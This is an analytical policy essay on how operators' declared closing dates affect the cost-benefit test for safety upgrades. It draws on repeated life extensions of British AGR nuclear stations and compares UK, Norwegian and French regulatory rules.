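Multiplying E by the £3,713 that each year adds to the limit in HSE's example gives:

| Chance of renewal | Expected life | Spending limit | £60,000 measure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 years | £18,600 | No |
| 20% | 6.25 years | £23,200 | No |
| 50% | 10 years | £37,100 | No |
| 70% | 16.7 years | £61,900 | Yes |
| 80% | 25 years | £92,800 | Yes |

The measure passes once p, the chance of renewal, exceeds about 0.69. Discounting the benefits at 1.5% a year raises this threshold to 0.76, while valuing a prevented fatality at £2.5 million lowers it to 0.50. The threshold also depends on the length of the term, because a company that renews every year would need a p of about 0.94 for the same expected operating life.

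HSE's allowance for uncertainty has a large effect. If the company has to show that the cost is at least three times the limit, its case for refusing the upgrade is no longer compelling once the expected life passes 5.4 years, and a 7% chance of renewal is enough to bring that about. A company that wants to rely on a five-year life therefore needs to show either that it has almost no prospect of extending, or that its other inputs are already cautious.

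The formula assumes the company is equally likely to renew each time, which is wrong for a plant that wears out. Suppose corrosion makes it impossible to run the plant more than 25 years past the first decision. With a renewal chance of 80%, the expected life at the first decision is then 16.8 years instead of the 25 the formula gives, and the measure barely passes. At the second decision the expected life is 14.8 years and the measure fails, so an inspector who does not require the measure at the first decision may not be able to require it later.

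### Earlier renewals as evidence

An inspector will rarely know the chance of renewal, but the plant's history gives some indication of it. Suppose that, of 1,000 plants on five-year terms, 900 have a 20% chance of renewal each time and the other 100 have an 80% chance. The inspector can't tell which are which.

At the first decision, the average expected life is about 8 years and the limit is £30,200, so the inspector does not ask for the measure. By the third decision, 36 of the 900 plants and 64 of the 100 are still running, so a plant that has reached this point has a 64% chance of belonging to the group that usually carries on. Its expected remaining life is about 18 years and the limit is £67,800, so the measure passes.

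The first ten years affect this calculation only by making the third promise to close in five years less believable than the first. They do not count as a benefit. The inspector can doubt the third promise without accusing the company of lying, since the 64 plants may have had good reasons to stay open.

These proportions are invented, and past extensions don't always predict future ones. If a high oil price caused both renewals and the price has since collapsed, they are weak evidence that a third will follow. The inspector should ask what caused each renewal and whether that cause still applies.

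### When it is reasonable to wait

An operator that does not know how long its plant will run may prefer to find out before paying for an upgrade. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of waiting to learn more before spending money that can't be recovered.

For example, suppose the company will learn in five years whether the plant has to close then or can run for another 20 years, and puts the chance of the longer run at 60%. The expected life today is 17 years, which gives a limit of £63,100, so the £60,000 measure is within the limit. But waiting has a 40% chance of saving the £60,000, which is worth £24,000 on average. The five years of lost protection are valued at £18,600, including the disproportion factor of 10, so waiting is slightly better value than fitting the measure now. If the chance of the longer run were 70%, waiting would save only £18,000 on average, and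 the company should fit the measure at once.

HSE's checklist makes no allowance for the value of waiting, so the company would probably have to fit the measure in both cases. HSE's withdrawn circular was stricter still and called for operators to carry out measures that seemed reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty was large or the worst accident could harm many people.

The case for waiting also depends on the company acting on what it learns. If the plant turns out to have another 20 years, the limit is then £74,300 and the company has to fit the measure. A company that instead declares another five years of operation keeps the savings from waiting without acting on what it learned. Option value can justify one such delay, but not a new one every five years once the company knows the plant will stay open.

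### Why closing dates keep moving

Repeated extensions look much the same from outside whatever their cause, but the cause affects how an inspector should forecast the next one.

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen an extension. A paper hosted by Oil & Gas IQ attributes longer field lives to better recovery techniques and, until shortly before it appeared, higher oil prices. According to the paper, companies may want to run ageing installations for up to 30 extra years. An operator that planned in the 1990s to close in 2015 may have made a sensible forecast given the prices and methods of the time. In such cases, the best an inspector can do is average the remaining life over plausible futures and revise that estimate when conditions change.

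Other operators choose the closing date themselves and gain by declaring one that is too early. The company in HSE's example has to spend £60,000 if it admits that its plant will run for 25 years, but nothing if it declares five, and it loses nothing by changing its mind later. In the earlier example of rebuilding costs, avoiding an explosion is worth about £25,000 to the company over 25 years, which is too little to justify spending £60,000.

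Even an honest manager who can't decide between closing in five years and closing in 15 has an incentive to put only the five-year figure in the safety case. Sales of old plant have a similar effect. The Oil & Gas IQ paper describes new owners who buy existing installations and want to get the most from them before decommissioning. The closing date was the seller's forecast, and the new owners may well have bought the platform because they thought it could run for longer.

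When the operator controls the closure date, p depends mainly on whether extending would be profitable, so an inspector can learn more from the plant's economics than from the announced date. The inspector could compare the date in the safety case with the dates in the company's budgets, maintenance contracts and statements to investors. If the operator of the hypothetical platform tells HSE that the platform will close in 2030 but tells investors that it will run until 2034, the operator should have to explain the difference.

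A government may also extend a service because it needs the output and the replacement is late. The RAF's Nimrod MR2 patrol aircraft are a non-industrial example. In 1998 the aircraft were nearly 30 years old and the Ministry of Defence planned to retire them in 2006, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of one of them, XV230. A new version, the MRA4, was to replace them.

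In October 2002, the MRA4 was still contracted to enter service in March 2005. A defence minister told Parliament that a risk analysis suggested a date later in 2005 and that the manufacturer had recently acknowledged a delay to the first flight (Hansard, 2002). The ministry kept the old MR2s flying. Australian Aviation later reported that the MR2s would retire by March 2010, two years earlier than then planned, although the MRA4 was not expected to be operational until 2012.

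Someone assessing a safety measure for the MR2 in 1998 would have counted about eight years of benefit, although the fleet flew for nearly 12 more. The chapter on XV230 blames budget cuts and constant reorganisation for weakening the safety regime, so it is not evidence that anyone refused an upgrade because the aircraft would soon retire. It does, however, criticise how the ministry treated an ageing fleet whose retirement had been delayed. Haddon-Cave thought the aircraft needed more care, resources and vigilance to fly safely until the extended date, but received less. A 1998 report had warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

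When a plant has to stay open until its replacement is ready, an inspector should forecast that date, allowing for how late similar projects have run. The need for the old plant's output makes an extension more likely, which increases the benefit of a retrofit. That need does not relax the duty to fit one, at least at a nuclear site.

A government may also need a fleet less than it appears to. The ministry retired the MR2 without a replacement and planned to cover the gap with ships, helicopters and Hercules transport aircraft. An inspector who assumed in the mid-2000s that the MR2 would have to fly until the MRA4 was ready would have overestimated the MR2's remaining life.

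### Objections to assuming a longer life

An operator might fairly object that it cannot prepare for a single extension that nobody could foresee. If it had good evidence that it would close in five years, and a fire at a competitor's plant then doubled its orders, it did nothing wrong by originally refusing the upgrade. By the time it extends and reconsiders, the upgrade may have become too expensive for the years left. That is bad luck for the people on the site, but punishing the operator would not make up for the years they spent without the upgrade's protection.

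The objection that an extension was unforeseeable gets weaker each time a company uses it, because one can estimate how often extensions happen without predicting their causes. If a company's last four closing dates all moved, for four different reasons, it can't predict what might move the fifth, but it can hardly claim that the fifth date is reliable.

A more serious difficulty is that a compulsory upgrade may close a useful plant early. Suppose the inspector estimates 17 years of remaining life and therefore requires the £60,000 measure. The company expects to make only £50,000 over the next five years and can't count on anything after that, so it closes the plant. The estimate then proves wrong because of the requirement it was used to justify, and the public loses whatever the plant produced.

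HSE ignores the finances of the individual company, so this would not be a defence. The calculation also might not include the risk of making the same product elsewhere. HSE's withdrawn circular subtracts any risk that a measure transfers to other people, but only as far as the dutyholder controls it. If production moves to a competitor's older and more dangerous plant, the total risk might rise while the ALARP calculation shows an improvement.

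ONR has more discretion. In deciding what action to take, it can consider the wider public interest and the effect on risk at another operator's site, as well as whether the operator has complied with the law. An inspector might therefore give a marginal plant more time or accept a partial measure. The company can also avoid the upgrade by making its five-year date binding, and it loses little by doing so if it does not expect to extend.

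The remaining objection is that assuming a longer life makes companies pay for equipment they hardly use. This would often happen. With a renewal chance of 70%, the £60,000 measure passes because the average plant runs for 16.7 years. But 30% of plants close after the first five years, and only 34% reach 20 years. About two-thirds therefore close before 16 years, the life needed to justify the measure in hindsight. The average is high because a minority of plants run for a very long time, including about 4% that last 50 years or more.

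The regulator can defend the measure on the grounds that nobody knew at the start which plants would close early, and that across the whole group it cost 9.7 times its benefit, just within the factor of 10. A company whose plant is among the two-thirds that closed early will feel that the regulator has wasted its money, but most safety equipment goes unused. Even over a full 25 years, the plant in HSE's example has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of the explosion that the measure prevents.

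This answer is weaker if the few very long-lived plants included in the average could not exist in practice. If corrosion or fatigue rules out a 50-year run, the expected life falls, and a 70% chance of renewal no longer justifies the measure. With a maximum life of 25 years, the expected life would be 13.9 years and the limit £51,500. An inspector who relies on expected life therefore needs an estimate of how long the plant can physically last, as well as its chance of renewal.

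## What happened when British plants were extended several times

The owners of seven British nuclear power stations have moved the closing dates repeatedly, so we can compare the lives they declared with how long the stations ran. In 2009 the stations had an average of 8.7 declared years left. If they close on the latest dates, they will have run for twice that long after 2009. The owners also kept adding safeguards to the old reactors, sometimes with only a few declared years left. It is harder to tell whether they rejected other safeguards because a station would soon close, since official reports mostly describe the upgrades that went ahead.

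### How far the closing dates moved

The seven stations use advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), in which carbon dioxide carries heat from a graphite core to the boilers. British Energy ran them until the French company EDF bought it in 2009. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), a report by the public spending watchdog, compares the closing dates as they stood at the takeover and in January 2022. The table adds earlier and later dates, with the year of each announcement in brackets.

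| Station | Opened | Dates up to the 2009 takeover | Later dates | Closed or now due to close | Slip since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point B | 1976 | 2011, then 2016 (2007) | 2023 (by 2015) | Closed 2022 | 6 years |
| Hunterston B | 1976 | 2011, then 2016 (2007) | 2023 (by 2015) | Closed January 2022 | 6 years |
| Dungeness B | 1983 | 2008, then 2018 (2004 or 2005) | 2028 (by 2021) | Closed June 2021 | 3 years |
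| Hartlepool | 1983 | 2014 | 2019 and 2024 (both by 2022), 2027 (2024), 2028 (2025) | Due March 2030 (2026) | 16 years |
| Heysham 1 | 1983 | 2014 | 2019 and 2024 (both by 2022), 2027 (2024), 2028 (2025) | Due March 2030 (2026) | 16 years |
| Heysham 2 | 1988 | 2023 | 2030, then 2028 (both by January 2022) | Due March 2030 (2024) | 7 years |
| Torness | 1988 | 2023 | 2030, then 2028 (both by January 2022) | Due March 2030 (2024) | 7 years |

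Dalton (2007), in *BE Announces Life Extensions For Hinkley Point B And Hunterston B*, reported that the two stations' closure date had moved from 2011 to 2016. The 2011 date was probably not their first, because it already allowed them 35 years of operation, compared with 25 for Dungeness B. EDF extended Hartlepool and Heysham 1 by five years twice, to 2019 and then 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International; Seed Daily). Their closure date later moved to March 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Life extensions announced for four UK plants*). World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026) covers the two most recent moves.

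In 2009, the stations had an average of 8.7 years left before their declared closure dates, counting in calendar years. The latest dates are an average of 8.7 years later, which doubles the average remaining life from 2009 to 17.4 years. Four of the stations are still running and might close early, but the average would be 15.1 years even if all four shut today.

In HSE's chemical-plant example, the spending limit is £32,400 for a remaining life of 8.7 years, the average declared in 2009, and £64,700 for 17.4 years, the latest declared average. The £60,000 measure is therefore within the limit only if the latest average is used.

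Hartlepool and Heysham 1 are the closest real case to the hypothetical company that kept extending by five years. EDF has extended them at least six times. Both were still running in December 2024, nine months after their March 2024 closure date, so the table must leave out an extension. They had five declared years left in 2009 and have about three and a half in October 2026. No announcement since the takeover can have left them more than 15 years to run. A measure that needed 16 years of operation to be reasonably practicable would therefore have failed that test every time, even though the plants are now due to run for 21 years from 2009.

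ONR's minimum of ten years for plants with no fixed closing date would have reduced the gap but not eliminated it, because all seven stations have run, or are due to run, for 12 to 21 years from 2009.

Some closures were brought forward. EDF moved the closure dates of Heysham 2 and Torness from 2030 to 2028, then restored the 2030 date in December 2024. Dungeness B closed seven years before its scheduled date of 2028 and had produced no electricity since 2018.

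These reversals are one reason not to apply the average slip mechanically. The Treasury's method of correcting a forecast by the average past error would add 8.7 years to the March 2030 closure date of the four remaining stations, moving it to late 2038. Hartlepool and Heysham 1 would be 55 years old by then, and their graphite may well not last that long. EDF's latest two extensions also added only one year and two years.

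### Why the declared dates were too early

The closing dates were partly accounting figures. NS Energy describes the Dungeness B extension as a change to the station's "accounting life-time", and EDF used similar words when it moved Hartlepool and Heysham 1 to 2019. An accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the cost of an asset in its books, and a cautious accountant may prefer a short one. An inspector who takes the closing date from the company's accounts may therefore assume too short a remaining life, because a cautious ALARP calculation needs a long one.

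The owners also said that they might extend again. When British Energy set 2016 as the closure date for Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B, it promised to study by 2013 whether they could run longer. EDF promised similar studies by 2016 when it set 2019 as the date for Hartlepool and Heysham 1. In 2008, Nick Wall, who managed maintenance shutdowns at Hinkley Point B, was confident of further extensions. "I do not see a cliff edge," he says in Kovan's article *New Outage Preparation Process Set Out at British Energy's Hinkley Point B*. The station ran for six years beyond the closure date then in force, so an inspector could have learned more about its remaining life from Wall than from the announced date.

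In 2007 the nuclear inspectorate completed safety reviews of Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B that covered the ten years to 2017, although both stations were then due to close in 2011. It found an "adequate basis for station operation" while British Energy carried out a programme of improvements, according to World Nuclear News' *Safety reviews complete for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B*. An improvement would have two and a half times the benefit if it protected people for ten years rather than four. We don't know which period the inspectors used, or whether they needed to choose one.

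EDF still controls the closing dates, which its board sets independently of the government and the regulators. The company wants to keep generating for as long as that is safe and commercially viable. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR prepared, explains that British nuclear site licences have no time limit. An operator does not need ONR's formal permission to extend a station's life, but it does need a valid safety case. None of these closing dates therefore seems to meet ONR's condition that the end of life be irrevocably fixed.

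An operator can also extend a station's life before the regulator is satisfied with its performance. In March 2025 ONR put Hartlepool under enhanced attention because of the number of incidents there, its conventional health and safety, and its production of safety cases. EDF extended the station's life twice in the next 16 months.

### Cracked graphite and damaged boilers

The main physical limit on an AGR's operating life is its graphite core, which EDF cannot replace. The core is a stack of bricks with channels for the fuel and the control rods. Stresses from radiation and heat build up and crack the bricks, and enough cracking could stop the control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down.

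According to nuclear-news' *Two ageing nuclear power stations will stay operational until 2030* (2026), a repost of a Telegraph article, EDF has to prove that this will not happen. It also has to show that it could shut the reactors down during an earthquake of a size expected once in 10,000 years, even though the chance of one before March 2030 is only about 1 in 2,900. A short remaining life does not relax this requirement, just as it does not relax a yearly limit on risk.

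The boilers at Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B were a second problem. Years at high temperature had damaged the tubes, and in 2006 engineers at Hunterston B found much more cracking than they expected. British Energy shut down the reactors at both stations for inspection and repair. By 2008 Hinkley Point B was running at about 70% power to keep temperatures down. Both stations had also gone back to inspecting every two years instead of every three, partly to collect data for a safety case that allowed operation with cracked bricks.

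Running at lower power and inspecting more often are recurring costs, so a short remaining life is not a reason to reject them. The same is true of shutting down and depressurising a reactor before refuelling it, which EDF has done at Heysham 2 and Torness since late 2020 because of equipment problems and the ageing graphite. EDF used to refuel those reactors at reduced power, and in June 2022 it decided not to resume doing so.

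EDF has also invested in finding out how much life the graphite has left. In late 2022 it began developing a tool to cut small samples from the control rod channels at Hartlepool and Heysham 1, where nobody had sampled the graphite before. It took 72 samples at Hartlepool in September 2024 and 72 at Heysham 1 the following February. As of January 2022, both stations were due to close in March 2024. The project looks like preparation for longer operation, and an inspector could use this kind of evidence to question a declared closure date.

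Of the three AGR stations that have closed, Dungeness B is the clearest case of a technical failure. EDF took it offline in 2018 after problems with its reactors and announced in June 2021 that it could not restart them. The National Audit Office attributes the closure to a fault in the reactor core. It does not say whether the fault was impossible to repair or not worth repairing, but nothing in its account suggests that the cost of a new safeguard closed the station.

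Hunterston B closed about 12 months before its 2023 closure date, and Hinkley Point B closed about 6 months before. Cracked graphite at both plants was probably the main reason.

Closing a station early can leave some of the danger in place, because the fuel accounts for about 99% of the station's radioactivity and takes years to remove. Preparations for removing it are best started five or six years before closure, but EDF had not begun them when Dungeness B closed. In 2022 EDF planned to start removing fuel in 2023 and to take six to ten years, which would leave fuel on the site until some time between 2029 and 2033. Had the station closed in 2028 as planned, removal would have taken four to six years and ended between 2032 and 2034. Closing seven years early therefore shortened the fuel's stay by perhaps one to three years, so a safeguard for handling or cooling the fuel lost much less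 of its value than a safeguard for the running reactor.

### Safety improvements late in a station's life

EDF kept adding safeguards as closure approached, which we would not expect if owners relied heavily on the remaining-life argument. The clearest example is an automatic leak termination system for Heysham 2 and Torness, which limits the harm if water leaks into a reactor and raises the pressure. In 2023, when both stations were due to close in 2028, EDF decided to install the system, and one of its stated aims was to keep the risk ALARP. Work was due to continue through 2025 and 2026. The system will probably protect the reactors for about four years, unless EDF extends their lives again.

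In 2016 EDF learned from National Grid that a nationwide power cut could last long enough to use up the water stored for cooling reactors after a shutdown. EDF worked on the problem at all its stations, and in 2023 it finished installing a back-up cooling system at Heysham 1 that draws on seawater. It then found that the seawater connection needed more work, and was still making changes in 2025.

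At Hartlepool, corroded tanks threatened the fuel supply to turbines that help to power essential equipment if the grid fails. EDF chose to replace the tanks instead of repairing them, and gave the new ones thicker walls to withstand an earthquake. It filled the first new tank in April 2025, when the station had less than two years left before its declared closure date. The leak termination system is stronger evidence that EDF will fit new safeguards to old plant, because the tank work mainly replaced part of an existing safeguard.

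EDF also used portable equipment to address another weakness at Hartlepool and Heysham 1. A revised risk assessment had shown that the boilers needed more independent supplies of water, and the plant was losing more cooling water as it deteriorated. EDF brought in water treatment trailers and an extra back-up pump. Trailers suit a station near closure because the owner can bring them in quickly and use them elsewhere afterwards, though EDF does not give this as its reason. It was still considering further improvements in 2025.

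EDF's strategy for Heysham 1 is to have no corrosion failures that affect safety before 2040, 13 years after the closing date of 2027 given in the national report. The station will still hold fuel for some of that time, and people will be working there.

### Whether owners put off or avoided upgrades

The leak termination system also shows how long an improvement can take. A safety review in 2008 concluded that the case for protecting Heysham 2 and Torness against water leaks was robust but needed some updates. The decision to install the system came 15 years later. If the owner had fitted it by 2010, it would have protected the reactors for 20 years before the current closing date, instead of about four.

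The national report does not explain the gap. A short remaining life is a poor explanation, because in 2008 the stations were not due to close until 2023, and EDF later moved that date to 2030. Another possibility is that the 2008 review called only for new analysis, and the need for a new system became clear later. If the review did call for the system, the work was postponed, not avoided, and most of its benefit was lost during the delay.

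Torness is more relevant to the remaining-life argument. Its reactors rely on gas circulators, large fans that push carbon dioxide through the core. In November 2023, after operators shut down one reactor for refuelling, four of its eight circulators at first failed to run on their variable-speed drives. The other four kept the reactor cool enough. Some of the drives had already failed in January that year, and EDF had been slow to carry out the corrective actions.

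EDF then improved its maintenance and arranged for specialists to look after the equipment and refurbish its circuit boards for the "remaining life of the stations". No failures have been recorded since. EDF did not say that it had considered new drives and rejected them because Torness would soon close, though an owner expecting to run the station for another 30 years might well have bought them.

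The money that owners set aside for extensions gives only partial support to the idea that longer lives bring more investment:

| Extension | Extra spending announced | Years added | Spending per station for each added year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeness B, 2004 or 2005 | £25 million | 10 | £2.5 million |
| Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B, 2007 | £90 million | 5 each | £9 million |
| Hartlepool and Heysham 1, 2026 | No material upfront capital | 2 each | Close to nothing upfront |
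| Sizewell B, 2026 | £800 million | 20 | £40 million |

Sizewell B, which opened in 1995, is Britain's only pressurised water reactor. World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026) reports that EDF will replace pipework, valves and pumps there and install new monitoring systems. Centrica, which owns a fifth of Hartlepool and Heysham 1, told investors in *Further life extensions for nuclear power stations* that those stations' two extra years needed no material upfront capital investment. The remaining-life argument predicts this contrast. But Dungeness B got twice as many extra years as Hinkley Point B and Hunterston B for about a quarter of the yearly spending.

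The sums are also hard to compare. They are in the prices of different years, they include repairs that keep a station earning revenue, and the Dungeness B figure leaves out work that British Energy had already budgeted for. An extension that needs "no material upfront capital" can still require spending on safety. When EDF announced its previous extensions, ONR told it to expect to update several safety cases at each station and to invest in keeping equipment reliable.

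The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led to a review of every British station. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The United Kingdom's Sixth National Report* (2013) reports the review's conclusion that Britain needed no significant corrective actions to comply with the international nuclear safety convention, though operators had identified ways to make their stations more resilient.

After Fukushima, EDF considered adding a filtered vent to Sizewell B. If the core melted through the reactor vessel, steam and other gases would quickly raise the pressure in the surrounding containment building. The vent would release them through a filter and a stack before the building failed. EDF decided to install it and expects to finish in the second half of this decade, at least 14 years after the accident. If it finishes in 2028, the vent will protect people for seven years up to the original closing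 date of 2035, or 27 years up to 2055. EDF links the project to the longer operating life.

The vent deals with severe accidents in pressurised water reactors, and an AGR would need different protection. The lack of a similar vent at the AGRs is therefore not evidence that EDF decided against one because those reactors were due to close sooner.

These examples show that EDF made significant safety improvements near the end of its stations' declared lives, and that some took many years. They don't show whether it avoided others. The 2026 national report gives examples of upgrades that progressed between 2022 and 2025, so it would not list a measure that EDF had considered and rejected. To find one, an inspector or researcher would need EDF's ALARP assessments, including the options it rejected and the remaining life it assumed for each.

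### Magnox stations and the North Sea

Britain's first nuclear power stations, the Magnox stations, had 26 reactors on 11 sites. Wylfa, the last to close, ran for 44 years, from 1971 to 2015. We can't tell from its long life whether its closing date was postponed unless we also know when its operator had expected to close it.

The same applies to the offshore platforms that have outlived their design life, because design life was not a forecast of when they would close. One could measure slip in the North Sea by comparing the end-of-production dates that operators declared in a single year for all their fields with the actual dates. The North Sea Transition Authority, which regulates oil and gas production, would be the obvious source.

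The comparison would have to include fields that closed early, because survivors alone would give too high an estimate of how far closure dates usually move. Among the AGRs, the closure dates of the four stations still running have slipped by an average of 11.5 years, and those of the three closed stations by an average of 5. The overall AGR average of 8.7 years would be a poor substitute for North Sea data, because an oil field runs down as it produces and a fall in the oil price can bring its closure forward.

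## Rules that tie continued operation to upgrades or closure

EDF did not need permission to change its reactors' closing dates. Some regulators have rules that make it harder for an operator to refuse an upgrade because its plant will close soon and then keep the plant open. These regulators can review the plant at set intervals, require consent for each extension, make upgrades a condition of an extension, or exempt the plant from upgrading if it closes by a fixed date. The US nuclear regulator instead accounts for a possible extension when it estimates an upgrade's benefits.

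Periodic review alone is the least effective way to stop operators from repeatedly deferring upgrades. The most effective is a rule that makes them choose between upgrading and closing, but such a rule can force them to buy equipment that protects people for only a few years.

### Periodic review of British nuclear plants

Licence Condition 15, one of the 36 standard conditions in a British nuclear site licence, requires the operator to review its safety cases periodically. ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for inspectors, explains that the operator has to compare the plant with current standards for new plant, make any reasonably practicable improvements, and identify ageing that might limit the plant's life.

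ONR's guidance *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) sets the ten-year cycle, since the condition gives no interval. ONR can also direct an operator to carry out a review sooner. Each review also covers, in less detail, the period beyond the next ten years, to the end of the plant's life and its decommissioning.

Under the guide, the operator should also normally finish improvements by ONR's decision date, which is a year after the operator submits its review. If that is not reasonably practicable, the operator has two more years. It needs a strong case to take longer, for example that equipment has a long delivery time. For a review submitted in January 2027, the normal deadline would be January 2028 and the later one January 2030.

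Besides impracticability and gross disproportion, ONR accepts the closing date as a reason for refusing an improvement if three things are true:

- The improvement would help only during normal operation.
- Installing it would take until after the final shutdown.
- The operator has guaranteed the shutdown date, for example in a letter to ONR.

Without a guarantee, ONR's ten-year minimum applies.

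This ground is narrow. If the fire-suppression system for the fuel building described earlier takes 18 months to install, and the operator guarantees that the building will close in four years, the system would work for two and a half years before closure. The operator could not refuse it on this ground but could still argue gross disproportion.

A letter also seems easier to withdraw than the "irrevocably fixed" end of life that ONR's ALARP guide sets as a condition. ONR does not explain what happens if an operator guarantees a date and later wants to extend it. The operator would have to reconsider the measures it had refused, but it would already have avoided paying for several years of protection.

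The guide's strongest protection against repeated deferral is that each review must cover recommendations from earlier reviews that the operator has not carried out. ONR expects "very strong ALARP arguments" for any that remain, so an operator that accepts an improvement in one review and still hasn't made it ten years later faces a harder test.

But an operator may avoid this test if it rejects the improvement at every review, because the improvement then never becomes an outstanding recommendation. An inspector would have to look for rejected options as well as unfinished work.

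A planned closure can also delay the review itself. The operator has to write a new safety case when a reactor stops generating, so ONR may let the operator postpone a review due a few years earlier and do both together. ONR considers how firmly the operator has committed to the closing date. If the operator later extends the reactor's life, the plant will have run for more than ten years without a full review, though interim reviews every one to three years should pick up some of the changes.

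Sometimes an operator cannot show that a plant will be safe until its next review, because nobody has enough experience of how plants of that age deteriorate. ONR then expects a strategy that covers the time until that review, or until a guaranteed shutdown date if there is an earlier one. The strategy has to include monitoring, any necessary research, cautious contingency plans and evidence that the operator has taken every reasonably practicable option.

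If a review is inadequate, ONR can use its other powers to direct the operator to do another, require specific improvements, or order the plant to stop. ONR simplified its inspection guide in December 2025 but reported no major change to the guide's intent, so it does not appear to have relaxed the basic duty.

### Whether an extension itself needs acceptance

Extending a nuclear plant's life is not a change that needs ONR's acceptance, as ONR confirmed in *EDF announces operating life extensions for Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2023) and *EDF lifetime extensions review* (2025).

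EDF needed ONR's agreement to run one reactor at Heysham 1 for an extra 143 days between inspections, although it did not need it to add two years to the whole station's life. Each reactor there has to shut down for inspection every three years, and ONR has to consent before it restarts. ONR gave its consent for Reactor 2 on 16 May 2022, so the reactor had to shut down again by 16 May 2025. EDF wanted to run it until 6 October, partly to avoid a clash with a shutdown at Hartlepool, and had to submit a safety case for ONR to assess.

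The safety case for the 143 days concerned a reactor that EDF would be running, whereas a closing date is only a forecast. An extension announced in 2026 does not allow EDF to run a reactor in 2029 if the graphite is no longer fit. But deciding whether a reactor can run safely until its next inspection does not show whether an upgrade refused ten years earlier would have been worth its cost.

Using a component beyond its design life can also lead to a regulatory decision. Jacobs divides the evidence an operator needs between periodic reviews and separate submissions, such as those under Licence Condition 22, which covers modifications. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains that operators' own arrangements may require ONR's agreement to the most significant modifications.

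For equipment past its design life, ONR's *Ageing and degradation management* calls for an updated safety case based on inspection results, operating experience and cautious assumptions. If uncertainty remains, the operator should consider plans to replace the component or modify the plant. These rules help keep existing safeguards working but do not necessarily require new ones.

The 2015 offshore safety case regulations require operators to review each installation's safety case thoroughly at least every five years. Operators also cannot make a "material" change until the regulator has accepted an updated safety case, according to OEUK, the offshore trade association formerly called Oil & Gas UK. A change is material if it is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the existing case.

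HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) lists use beyond the original design life as an example of a change likely to be material. A change can be material even if the operator does not need to alter any safety measures. HSE wrote this guidance for the 2005 regulations, but the guidance on the 2015 regulations uses much the same definition, so the example probably still applies. The operator decides whether a change is material, and HSE can challenge the operator's decision.

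HSE's example concerns design life, so it does not clearly cover a change to an announced closing date. The hypothetical platform from the first section passed its design life in 2020, so its operator would have needed acceptance to keep using it. Moving the closing date from 2030 to 2034 would require acceptance again only if the change affected the basis of the current safety case. Many of Britain's fixed platforms have already passed their design life.

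The decision also concerns the change itself. HSE may consider how the change affects the rest of the safety case, but an operator does not automatically have to reconsider every upgrade it has refused. HSE also found that operators of floating production units varied widely in how they applied industry guidance on life extension.

### Norway requires consent to continue

Norway's offshore Management Regulations require an operator to obtain consent from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024) before using an installation beyond the lifetime assumed in its earlier approval. The industry's own guideline, OLF Guideline 122, covers how to assess and document a longer life, and HSE has listed it among its resources on ageing installations.

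A Norwegian platform legally needs the regulator's consent to run past its approved life, so the operator has to produce evidence before the extension starts. A British nuclear station can run past its announced closing date without such consent, as long as it has a valid safety case.

The system also discourages repeated short extensions, because extending by five years four times takes four applications, while a single 20-year extension takes one. An operator that wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason to declare a realistic life, and a retrofit's benefit is then counted over 20 years instead of five.

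But consent does not by itself determine which upgrades the operator must make. If the regulator accepts a short remaining life as a reason not to fit a safeguard, the operator can make the same argument in each application. The regulator has granted many extensions, so the first approved lifetime is not a binding end date in ONR's sense. Consent works against repeated deferral only if the regulator reviews the safeguards rejected earlier and is willing to attach conditions.

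The direct cost is mainly the engineering work for the application, much of which a careful operator would have to do anyway. A late decision could cost far more, because production would have to stop when the existing approval expired.

### France requires upgrades in return for ten more years

French reactor licences have no end date either, and the regulator reviews each reactor every ten years. The fourth review was especially important for EDF's 32 oldest reactors, which produce 900 megawatts each and entered service between 1977 and 1988. Their designers had planned for 40 years of operation, so running them longer meant updating design studies or replacing equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

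In February 2021 the regulator, then called ASN, concluded that the reactors could run for another ten years if EDF made the improvements it had planned and the further ones that ASN required (ASN, 2021). EDF stated in its *Universal Registration Document 2020* that it aimed to bring the reactors' safety as close as possible to that of the EPR, its newest reactor design.

This is more demanding than a review of individual gaps, because EDF had to compare a 1970s reactor with a modern one and get as near to the modern standard as it could. According to ASN, the improvements deal with fires, floods and earthquakes, the used fuel pool, and accidents in which the core melts. They include equipment to spread and cool a molten core beneath the reactor vessel, which the original design lacked.

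EDF can finish some of this work after the ten years begin, because ASN's timetable for each reactor runs from the year before its ten-yearly shutdown to five years after it. An improvement completed in the fifth year protects people for only the remaining five years, unless EDF extends the reactor's life again.

Tricastin 1 was the first reactor to go through the process. EDF disconnected it on 1 June 2019 and restarted it on 19 December. In 2023 it became the first French reactor licensed to run beyond 40 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

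A French operator could therefore try to defer upgrades by missing deadlines instead of by declaring a short operating life. World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors* reports that EDF must publish a yearly account of its progress and of whether it and its contractors have the industrial capacity to finish on time. EDF's plans for each reactor also go to a public inquiry. These requirements make delays visible, but a shortage of welders or engineers could still cause them.

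The cost of the upgrades is hard to separate from that of ordinary renewal. In 2020 EDF estimated that its refurbishment programme for the whole French fleet would cost €49.4 billion between 2014 and 2025, an average of about €0.9 billion for each of the 56 reactors. This is only a rough guide to the scale of spending, because the programme includes replacing worn equipment as well as improving safety, and some fourth-review work falls after 2025. Even so, it is far more than was spent upfront on the two-year extensions at Hartlepool and Heysham 1, which needed no material upfront capital.

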